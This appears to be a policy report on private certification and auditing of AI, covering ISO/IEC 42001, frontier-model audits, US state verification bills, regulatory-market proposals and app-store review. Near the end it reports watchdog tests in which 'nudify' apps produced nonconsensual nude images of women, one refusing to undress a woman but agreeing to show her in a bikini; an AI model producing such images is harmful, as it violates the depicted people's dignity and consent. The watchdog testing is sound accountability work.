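# Private certification and auditing of AI systems: who can credibly govern it

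## What private certification and auditing are, and what makes them credible

In private certification and auditing, a body outside government checks a product or company. In AI, these bodies are app stores and marketplaces that decide which chatbots and agents to distribute, certifiers that issue seals, and auditors that examine the companies building the most capable models. They are needed because the people who must make decisions about an AI system can rarely look inside it. A hospital buying a triage assistant sees a demonstration and a contract, its patients see a chat window, and a legislator writing rules for such products sees what the developers choose to publish. All of them have to rely on someone who can see more, so they need a way to judge whether that checker is credible.

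The problem predates chatbots. In the 1980s, American Airlines extended its booking program to other airlines, and an audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president defended this as the reason for having built the system. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the case and adds that outputs alone reveal less as systems grow. Anyone can check whether a calculator adds two numbers correctly, but hardly anyone could work out from the results alone how an admissions algorithm weighed essays against grades.

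### Roles and vocabulary

Any private certification or auditing arrangement has five roles. A standard-setter specifies what the product or company must do. An assessor gathers evidence and compares it with the standard. The assessed company supplies the evidence and often pays the fee. Buyers, users, insurers, investors and courts rely on the result. An overseer monitors the assessor. These roles can overlap. For example, a certifier may own the scheme under which it issues certificates.

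Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the two Geneva organisations that publish international technical standards. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". In legislation the phrase usually means, more narrowly, the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets the law. Certification is a formal statement, by a body independent of the maker and the user, that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. If the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is confirmation by a recognised body that a certifier or auditor is competent, impartial and consistent.

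In an audit, as ISO/IEC uses the term, auditors gather information and evaluate it objectively to determine how far a company or product meets requirements set in advance. AI researchers have started to ask for more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for outside examinations that rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and calls for auditors to check a company's own safety claims as well as its compliance with standards. The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

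ISO/IEC counts a consultant who performs a company's internal audit under that company's control as part of the company, so hiring an outsider does not by itself make an audit external.

### What each kind of checker can do

A platform operator runs a store, marketplace or registry and decides what may appear there. It has the most direct power, since it can refuse a chatbot or take it down, as a phone's app store can with any app. It is harder to argue that the operator has no stake in the outcome. ISO/IEC group a product's advertisers and promoters with its maker, and a store that earns money from what it lists seems closer to them than to a neutral outsider.

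A certifier can withhold, suspend or withdraw a certificate, but the product stays on sale unless a law or an important customer requires the certificate.

An auditor can only report its findings, not impose penalties. Illinois passed the first US state law that requires large AI developers to hire outside auditors. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation, and make recommendations. To seek penalties, the state's attorney general has to bring a civil action.

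### Testing a model, auditing a company, certifying a management system

People often confuse these three activities, which most benefits whoever has done the least. Testing measures one or more characteristics of a product by a set procedure. It doesn't establish whether the result is good enough or whether the company acted on it.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, once published a notice, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explaining that it had never meant to claim "to have audited anything". It has since reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, using unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits in their sense of the word, though at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. They also explain that tests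 of a model cannot replace an audit of its developer, because risk depends on the model, the hardware and the company's decision-making together, and a model can do harm inside the company without reaching a customer.

Another kind of certification covers a company's management system. In AI, the usual standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. Private certification bodies, not ISO itself, issue the certificates. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold one, according to CEPA, a policy institute, and some of these certificates cover only parts of a company's AI operations. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for handling risk, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT answers correctly or whether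 someone can misuse Claude.

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates this point with a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord can't provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe, because the heating element could start a fire.

### The case for private checking, and the case against

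Some of what an assessor needs is legitimately secret, so developers should not have to publish everything. They already withhold details of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, and they have trade secrets and customer data to protect. Somebody has to read this material in confidence and give outsiders a conclusion they can use, roughly as financial auditors do with a company's books.

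A company's own staff are poorly placed to verify its safety claims. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product can launch on time, and to the tendency of close-knit teams to talk themselves out of doubts. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification. Careless developers also have a market advantage, because they can make the same safety claims as careful ones at lower cost. Carnahan and Phelps consider self-declaration appropriate when the consequences of failure are low, when suitable penalties exist for bad products, or when someone can remove those products from the market. Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly because its worst failures could be grave, the penalties are mostly new and untried, and nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work)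 are public.

That argument supports using outside auditors, but the evidence that they should be private is thinner. The best examples Brundage and colleagues give of outside testing that led developers to fix problems before release come from two public bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. They argue for private auditors because governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as fast as the models change. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, likewise found too few experts who understand both AI and certification, and warned that governments need trained staff, or the budget to hire and train them, to steer the field. Brundage and colleagues add a political reason, which is that private auditors keep oversight of AI from being concentrated in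 a single institution. These arguments are reasonable, but several of Brundage's co-authors work at organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures, and so have a stake in private auditing.

One argument against private AI auditing is the record of financial auditing. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after their auditors had approved their accounts, and Brundage and colleagues take both as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI would start in that position, because there are only a few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues also describe an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. A weak audit may then be worse than none if it leads a hospital to stop asking questions.

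Trade groups also object that compulsory audits are premature. According to *Show Your Work*, a report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois law because no certified auditors, auditing methods or settled safety standards yet existed. The Center calls the argument weak, but the factual claim behind it is hard to dismiss. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government conceded that the quality of what British AI assurance firms sell is "currently unclear", and cited a World Privacy Forum estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

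Legislators need not wait for the profession to mature. The Schwartz Reisman Institute found that certifiers and auditors invest in schemes, tools and training only when they expect customers, so a legislature that waits for a mature profession before creating any demand could wait a very long time. Illinois left about eighteen months between signing its law and the first audit duty, and it is unclear whether that is enough.

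Few serious advocates want private bodies to work alone. The disagreement is over how much public control a private system needs. Brundage and colleagues would have governments set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent audits. The Schwartz Reisman Institute goes further and argues that legitimate government, not standards committees, should decide what responsible AI should achieve, because that is a question about a society's values.

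### Five tests of credibility

Older industries have lists of what makes a checker trustworthy. Carnahan and Phelps name competence, consistency and impartiality, while *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) names independence, autonomy, accountability and competence. Neither list includes access to evidence, perhaps because a test laboratory can usually buy the product it tests, whereas nobody can buy a developer's training records. A usable list for AI has five items: competence, independence, access to evidence, power to impose consequences, and accountability for the checker's own errors.

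*Competence* means knowing enough about AI and how to check it to notice what is wrong. British assurance firms have told the UK government that they struggle to find people who understand machine learning as well as law and governance. As of September 2025, the UK's national accreditation service had not accredited any of the organisations that issue training certificates in AI assurance.

*Independence* has two parts, which ISO/IEC keep separate: objectivity about the outcome, and freedom from another organisation's control. An assessor can be fair and still be under another organisation's control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the second part through twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and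 translated test data into Kiswahili, but no record shows that it ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests without controlling the computers, funding and model access behind them never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small and the authors did the grading, but the distinction between taking part in an evaluation and having authority over it also applies to commercial auditors.

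Most current checking falls short on *access to evidence*. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers. The rules for certifiers do little to help. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers impartiality but does not cover the evidence behind an audit.

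Someone must have the *power to impose consequences*, though it need not be the checker. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

*Accountability for the checker's own errors* concerns what happens to an auditor who misses something, leaks something or lies. Under a California law of September 2026, members of the public will be able to report a registered AI auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove that auditor from the register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Leaks are a worry because a body with deep access to several developers is itself worth attacking. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed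 its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Accreditation helps, but the chain of checking still ends in a self-declaration. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies vouch for their own compliance with the standard that governs them, sometimes with peer reviews in support.

In practice, a body can meet one test and fall short on another. A store operator has plenty of power but doubtful independence, while a nonprofit evaluator tends to be independent but have little power.

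### How far private checking had come by December 2026

Voluntary checking of AI systems is already a business. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024 and valued it at £1.01 billion, although specialist outside assessors were a fairly small part of it. In January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, the first such accreditation under its scheme. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the trade body techUK, investors now ask for assurance evidence before investing, and insurers consider it when deciding on cover. The nonprofit METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

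Some developers have changed their minds about making outside testing mandatory. In 2024 Anthropic expected it to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted years of trial and error first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing and auditing, with power to block a model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill.

US law still requires little outside auditing of AI. In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) found that Illinois had the only AI statute in the country that required an outside audit. New York had passed a similar clause but dropped it after months of negotiation. California followed in September with a voluntary scheme (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The state will designate private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations", but developers don't have to hire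 them. California must publish its criteria by January 2028, and its register of auditors need not open until 2029. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft would have a federal centre license such organisations and require large developers to engage one twice a year. Virginia has so far only ordered a study (Virginia General Assembly, *Chapter 426*).

The European Union had the most detailed rules for high-risk AI systems, but in June 2026 it postponed some of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. The first compulsory audits in Illinois fall in 2028.

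## Who writes the standard

Whoever writes the standard for an audit determines much of the result in advance. Even a strict auditor will issue a clean report if the standard is lax. The possible authors differ in how fast they can revise the standard and what they stand to gain from it.

### Companies and evaluators that write their own rules

A platform operator decides alone what to distribute. It can change its rules overnight, which helps when a new kind of abuse appears. It can also write them to suit its own business, as American Airlines did with the ranking rules in its booking program.

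Developers of frontier models write their own safety frameworks and have started to describe how outsiders should check them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of these developers, sets out its members' practices for outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer a lot of room to judge when that is. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, says companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre.

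The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent organisations that test AI models, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and openness about their work. A small group like this can revise its text quickly. Its members stand to gain from the standard, since better access makes their work easier, but on this point their interests mostly match the public's. AEF-1 governs the terms of an evaluation but does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. It also has no legal force, so a developer that dislikes the conditions can look for an evaluator who asks for less.

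### Consensus bodies

Committees of experts write most formal standards, negotiating each text until their members can accept it. ISO, IEC, the engineers' association IEEE, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC all work this way. Governments take part but seldom control the result. NIST, the US government's measurement agency, planned to write a first draft of a standard for testing AI, then hand it over and keep no more influence than a typical contributor.

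The first European standard written to support the EU's AI Act dates from July 2026, according to CEPA, almost two years after the Act came into force in August 2024. Once the European Commission formally recognises that standard, the law will presume that companies following it comply with the matching requirements, so the committee that wrote the standard will in effect have set many of the detailed rules.

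In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) object to giving committees this much influence. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which their proposals would regulate. They object partly because large corporations can afford to send experts to the committees. In one study of American accounting standards, industry groups supplied 60 to 65% of the comments on drafts.

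Hadfield and Clark's deeper objection is that standards committees are poorly placed to decide what counts as bias, even if their members are chosen fairly. ISO/IEC published a technical report on bias in AI in 2021 that lists statistical measures of bias. Outside AI, judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination, using legal concepts developed over many cases, and they are accountable to the public in a way that engineers on a committee are not. Hadfield and Clark think it unreasonable even to expect consensus on such questions.

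The search for consensus can also keep specifics out of a standard. The AI Standards Hub lists an ISO/IEC specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems that gives no exact metrics or thresholds, on the grounds that they vary from system to system. Working groups can still agree on specifics, as one at IEEE did in April 2026 when it approved a draft that includes a scoring method for the trustworthiness of AI systems.

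### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best example of a standard about process. For example, an insurer that uses a chatbot to answer questions about claims decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then states which of the standard's listed controls, such as keeping records of data, it applies and why it leaves any out.

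The certifier reads these documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the insurer does what it has promised. For example, it checks whether the insurer carried out the risk assessment, and whether anyone logged the error and fixed the cause when the chatbot misquoted a policy. If satisfied, the certifier issues a certificate that names the company, describes the part of the business it covers, and states that the management system there conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier normally returns every year for a smaller check and repeats the full audit after three years.

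None of this shows a customer how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose the insurer decides that a 5% error rate is acceptable. The certifier can check that the insurer measures the rate and acts when it rises above 5%, but the standard sets no maximum error rate, so the certifier can't use it to reject 5% as too high. The certificate also belongs to the organisation, so the insurer can keep the certificate even if it replaces the model next month.

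A certificate like this still has some value, because a company that never records its failures is unlikely to correct them. Synthesia, a London AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given it a structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. A hospital or bank could reasonably demand the certificate from a supplier and ask separately for test results on the product it plans to buy.

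### Standards that name a result

An outcome standard states what the system must achieve and leaves the method open. China has something close to this for chatbots. Hadfield and Clark describe a 2024 standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second requirement is sensible because a model could meet the first by refusing everything.

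The same standard tells developers to assemble the question banks, with at least 500 questions of each kind. This is a weakness, because a developer can make 95% easier to reach by writing easy questions. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody yet knows how these rules affect the quality or cost of the models.

China's standard came out quickly because the government could direct the work. Democratic governments have a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they often lack the technical staff to turn that decision into a test. A new administration can also discard the work. In 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities, and his successor rescinded the order in January 2025. Governments find it easier to cooperate on methods of measurement. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network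 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives shared guidance on automated testing. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union and Kenya.

An outcome standard also needs a measurable outcome. Car crashes can be measured, but it is much harder to measure the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. A careful buyer would want evidence about both how a company builds a system and what the system then does, but *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reports that few existing resources for evaluating AI address both.

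### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose that government decide what results it wants and that private firms compete to find ways of achieving them. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and published a revised version in a law journal in 2026.

In their scheme a government sets outcomes, as numbers or general principles, and licenses several private regulators. Each AI company must buy the services of one regulator, but may choose which and may switch. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements and monitors its clients, and the government can authorise it to fine them. The government measures how each regulator's clients perform, and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence if they fall short.

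Self-driving cars show the idea at its best. A government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might collect data from its clients' cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving patterns before they cause a crash, while a competitor tries something else. The government can judge both by counting accidents, without understanding either method in detail. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will draw investors and engineers to invent such tools, a job they don't expect the public sector to do well.

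Their example for frontier models is harder. A government would license firms to red-team models, or deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, and the target outcome would be a low risk of misuse for biological weapons. An expert group would judge each applicant against a general principle, roughly that its testing should warrant high confidence that a model does not make it easier for terrorists to produce dangerous toxins. The experts would work out what "high confidence" means as they went along and might later replace it with specific metrics. But the government would then be judging a testing method instead of counting results, which takes the kind of expertise that the scheme was meant to find elsewhere.

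Private regulators could also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven of them checking whether facial recognition treats demographic groups alike. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one convenes jury-like panels. Each country licenses the methods it trusts, and a company picks a regulator that its target markets accept. Countries could then keep different rules without making companies go through a separate process in each one. Attempts to agree on a single global rule have a poor record. Governments began trying to harmonise their rules for medical devices in 1992 and had still not succeeded twenty years later.

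A market of private regulators needs a large industry to regulate. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government supervising five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and they accept that two or three developers could not sustain competition among regulators. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so a government might have to supervise about as many regulators as there are companies. The scheme seems better suited to hospitals' diagnostic tools or banks' lending software.

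### From the proposal to the state bills

American legislators have adopted the idea under the name "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). California's SB 813 went furthest, and its provisions on who should write the standard changed twice in about eighteen months.

The first version of California Sen. Jerry McNerney's bill, from 2025, would have had private nonprofit panels write voluntary standards and certify companies against them. Certified companies would have gained some legal protection, according to McNerney's office. By June 2026, the bill gave the task to a seven-member state commission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the commission would have written two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and an advanced one for companies that went well beyond it.

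Industry groups criticized the commission. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. It also complained that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking, with public comment and court review. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that different states might define best practice in conflicting ways.

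The legislature dropped the commission. The final version of SB 813 leaves the detailed standard to the verifier, subject to a state agency's approval. The bill asks each IVO applicant to propose the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it wants to use. The agency will decide whether the applicant qualifies, with advice from working groups that must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

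California's law is far from what Hadfield and Clark proposed. It keeps a form of licence, but it sets no safety outcome that verified systems must reach and does not require any company to hire a verifier. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance still opposed the bill because it would create a Californian regime while national and international standards were developing. OpenAI supported the bill and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. The discussion draft in Congress is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal because it would make audits compulsory.

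Other states have not got as far. A Minnesota bill would have created an IVO licence and an advisory council. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives, one witness, from the nonprofit Fathom, appeared at the committee hearing, and the committee then set the bill aside. The Senate version, introduced in March 2026, was still in committee at the last update of track.mn's *SF4636* (2026). Minnesota's bills lapse at the end of each two-year legislature, so supporters will have to introduce a new bill in 2027. TechNet's letter on the California bill mentions an IVO proposal in Ohio's HB 628 and a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5.

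Fathom, which says it takes no money from corporations, is behind much of this activity and sponsored SB 813. In February 2026 it held a workshop on IVOs in Paris, with two panels and a simulation of how the system might work. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports a consensus among participants that AI needs competitive markets of independent verifiers. This consensus is weak evidence that such markets are needed, because Fathom organised the workshop and Hadfield gave the keynote.

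Workshop panellists pointed out that a typical evaluation tests a handful of prompts, while serious failures can emerge after hundreds of exchanges with a user. They also admitted that companies' demand for independent assurance is still too weak, and that venture capitalists hesitate to invest in a market whose ability to grow is unproven. A voluntary law does little to fix these problems.

### Does competition reward rigour or leniency?

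Fathom expects competition among IVOs to drive a "race to the top" in the quality of evaluations. But in Hadfield and Clark's own design, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and the licence is meant to keep quality from falling. A central risk they identify is that a regulator can win clients by being lenient if the government can't tell when quality slips.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled the problem mathematically in *Both eyes open*. Each private regulator first chooses whether to spend one unit of profit on good detection. In the main example, a good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. AI companies see which kind of regulator they face, then decide whether to develop safely. They are racing for a prize, and a company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. If a regulator catches it, it must slow to half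 the speed of a safe company. Over many rounds, regulators and companies tend to copy the peers that earn the most.

The government in the model can't see which regulators are good, so it has to base its payments on something it can observe. Suppose it pays 1.2 units whenever a regulator catches an unsafe company. Companies behave well under a good regulator, so that regulator catches nobody and loses the one unit it invested. A poor regulator also catches nobody, but it breaks even because it invested nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to neglecting safety. Bova and colleagues call this kind of payment a bounty and warn that it looks more efficient than it is.

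Now suppose the government pays every regulator 1.2 units per company and takes the money back when it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe one. The good regulator, whose clients behave, ends up 0.2 units ahead. The poor regulator's clients cut corners, so it loses the payment and earns nothing. Under these "vigilant incentives" it pays to be good, provided that

g > (r_L − r_H) / (1 − p_L²)

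Here g is the payment, r_L − r_H is the extra profit from being a poor regulator, and p_L is the chance that a poor regulator catches an unsafe company. When p_L is zero, the payment only has to cover the extra cost of doing the job well. If poor regulators caught half the unsafe companies, the payment would have to be a third higher, because they would keep their money more often.

Safety requires both adequate payment and detection good enough to change what companies do. If companies cut corners regardless of who regulates them, a good regulator in the example recovers on average only about 0.43 units of its one-unit cost, and gives up. Even in the favourable case, some regulators become complacent once their clients behave, and unsafe conduct returns for a while.

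The model matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose, and it leaves out collusion, so it does not settle the argument about leniency. In their discussion, Bova and colleagues say that AI companies will probably pay more to regulators they expect to judge them favourably. They add that when the prize for being first is large, these payments could outweigh anything the government offers. A company might also pay extra for a regulator whose approval carries prestige, which would partly counter the incentive for leniency.

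Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that inspects companies directly and detects just as well. The government reduced risk more, but it also punished companies for taking risks that society would have accepted, and on balance the market did better. In the model, overregulation matters little once the damage to outsiders is large, so the case for a market over a competent public inspector should be weakest for the most dangerous systems. The comparison leaves open whether a government could detect as well as private specialists.

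Critics can cite two failures of private checking. Credit rating agencies misjudged the securities behind the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing did much of the certification work on its own 737 MAX. Hadfield and Clark blame weak public oversight for both. The rating agencies were shielded from liability and had no formal supervision, and the US aviation regulator's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported. For AI, they suggest limiting any one private regulator's market share, setting rules that make it easy to switch regulators, and relying on competitors to expose each other's cheating.

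The reply is fair as history, but it considerably weakens the argument that governments need private regulators because they lack expertise. The scheme works only if a government has enough expertise to notice what a private regulator missed. Hadfield and Clark accept that states will still have to recruit technical staff, though perhaps fewer. Easy switching lets a company leave a regulator that is expensive, but also one that is strict.

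Competition is likely to raise quality only where someone other than the assessed company can tell good checking from bad and rewards it. SB 813 provides little of this. It offers verifiers no public money that the state could withhold. Under its suspension procedures, the agency must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity, among other things. The law covers failure to spot a dangerous system only so far as it calls a verifier's competence into question. Verifiers in California will depend mainly on how much customers and insurers value a strict verdict.

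### Signs of a weak standard

Vague terms are the easiest sign to spot. The Illinois law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors know what that means because their profession has spent decades writing it down, but AI auditors have no equivalent yet, so each will have to interpret the phrase for itself. Vague terms do less harm when someone accountable has the job of defining them, as the expert group would in Hadfield and Clark's example. One way to test a standard is to ask whether two competent auditors with the same evidence would have to reach the same verdict.

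It is a bad sign when the company being assessed chooses the criteria. In Illinois the developer writes the safety framework it must follow, so a cautious developer can expose itself to more criticism than a careless one that promised little. A NIST draft from August 2026 gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The method is useful for a company that wants to understand its own system, but it would be a poor basis for a certificate, because a company that picks its own tests can avoid the ones it expects to fail. Buyers should ask who set the thresholds and whether that party had already seen the results.

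A standard measures only administration if a company can meet every requirement without anyone running the system. This can be hard to recognise because the paperwork can be excellent. The European standard of July 2026 deals with how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Such records can show that a test took place and that a manager approved it, but a buyer also needs the result, the version tested, and the name of whoever ran the test.

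## How app stores review apps, and what their record shows

Apple's and Google's app stores already apply private rules to millions of products, including AI apps. Apple's process is well documented, partly because a 2020 lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought Apple's internal documents and review staff into court.

### From submission to removal

A developer first registers with Apple and gets a certificate to sign its code, so that Apple can trace a harmful app to its developer. Apple rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). With each submission, the developer promises that the app follows the rules and has no hidden features. The developer must resubmit the app after every change, even a bug fix.

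Apple's software then scans the submission for known malware, compares the app with others to spot copies, and flags suspicious changes in updates. Next, a human reviewer checks that the app does what its description promises and that the permissions it requests make sense. A tic-tac-toe game, for example, doesn't need the camera. People are better than software at judging this, and at deciding whether a nude image belongs in a medical app.

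The reviewers have little time for each app. At the time of the trial in 2021, Apple had about 500 reviewers. Cult of Mac reported testimony from Trystan Kosmynka, who ran app review, that developers sent in around 5 million submissions a year. That is about 40 per reviewer per working day. By 2025, submissions had risen to 9.1 million. Apple attributes the increase to AI tools that make apps easier to build, and uses AI to help its reviewers keep up.

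If Apple rejects an app, it tells the developer which guideline the app broke. The developer can reply, fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal. The developer can also propose a change to the guideline, according to Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*.

Apple keeps monitoring an app after release. Its *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), published to comply with EU law, describes tools that scan customer reviews for signs of trouble and look for apps whose functions have changed since approval. The tools pass suspicious apps to a person, who decides whether to remove them. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed to defraud users.

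This kind of change is harder to notice in AI apps, many of which send the user's words or photos to a model on a remote server. The developer or the model's supplier can replace that model without changing the code on the phone, so Apple has no new submission to review.

### What the rejection rate leaves out

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 2,172,472 apps in the store. During the year Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23.0%. It later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected.

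A 23% rejection rate doesn't show how many bad apps get through. Suppose two stores each receive 100 submissions and correctly reject 23. At the first store, only those 23 broke the rules, so its review had a sensitivity (the share of problematic items that a check flags) of 100%. At the second, 60 broke the rules, so 37 bad apps went on sale and the review's sensitivity was 38%.

Changes in the rate are hard to interpret for the same reason. Apple rejected 33% of submissions in 2017 and 40% in 2020, according to trial testimony that Cult of Mac and Courthouse News reported. The fall to 23% could mean that reviewers have become more lenient or that developers have become more careful.

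Most rejections also have little to do with danger. In 2025 Apple cited its performance rules, which cover problems such as unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions, in 1,354,418 rejections. It cited its safety rules in 151,159, or about 7%. Apple also removed 166,899 apps, about 98% of them for fraud or in a clean-up of outdated apps, and 360 for sexual or pornographic content.

Both sides in Epic's case against Apple cited rejection rates, but the judge wrote that these did not measure errors, because Apple could approve or reject an app for good or bad reasons. The best figure she had came from Philip Shoemaker, a former head of app review, who put the error rate at around 15% in 2015. She considered that relatively small, but the figure is of limited use without knowing how many of the errors were bad apps that Apple let in and how many were good apps that it turned away.

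Measuring sensitivity requires someone to test apps that the store has already approved.

### The "nudify" apps

One such test, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (January 2026), looked for "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or near-nude image. The project is the research arm of Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group.

Both stores prohibit such apps. Google's policy bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke. Apple relies on a broader ban on offensive material, including anything "overtly sexual or pornographic". A bipartisan group of state attorneys general had already pressed both companies about nonconsensual deepfakes, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026).

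The researchers searched each store for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list the broadcaster CNBC had shared. They tested only the apps' free features, using AI-generated pictures of fictional women. With image and video generators, they uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her. With face-swapping apps, they tried to put her face on a nude body.

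They found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could produce such images. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. According to AppMagic, an analytics firm, the apps had reached about 705 million downloads and earned $117 million.

Those totals overstate how much people used the apps for undressing, because many are general photo or video tools with other uses. One was advertised as a way to try on outfits. The researchers also counted apps that put women in bikinis, and some apps they hadn't tested because the home screen already offered templates for undressing. But the central finding doesn't depend on any of this. One popular app, DreamFace, turned a picture of a woman in a sweater and jeans into a topless video on request. Apple's store listed it as suitable for children aged nine and over.

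Both companies asked the researchers for the list of apps but declined to comment to them. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 apps (the researchers counted 27) and warned other developers that they risked removal. Google told CNBC that it had suspended several apps and was continuing its review, and within hours it had removed 31. Apple removed only 360 apps for sexual content in all of 2025. A list that a small watchdog made using free accounts led Apple to remove about a thirteenth as many in a few days.

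Some developers seemed surprised by what their apps could do. The Polish maker of the dressing-up app admitted that it should not behave that way and released a stricter Android version the same day. The developer of a face-swapping app called the result a "potential edge case or enforcement gap". A reviewer who checks whether an app matches its description could easily approve such an app. To find the problem, someone has to ask the app more than once to do things it shouldn't. For example, the iPhone version of one app refused to undress a woman but agreed to show her dancing in a bikini.

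In April the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* examined how people find these apps. Using new accounts, the researchers searched each store for seven terms, including "deepnude" and "face swap", and tested the first ten results for each. In Apple's store, 18 of the 46 different apps could undress women or show them scantily clad, as could 20 of the 49 on Google Play. That is about 40% of the results for these suggestive searches in each store, not of all apps.

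The stores also helped people find the apps. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for a nudify app. Google showed a row of advertisements in two searches, and one of the advertised apps offered to remove the clothes from a photo of a real person. Apple's autocomplete suggested searches that led to nine more such apps, and Google's led to two. Across the investigation, 31 of the apps had age ratings that made them available to minors.

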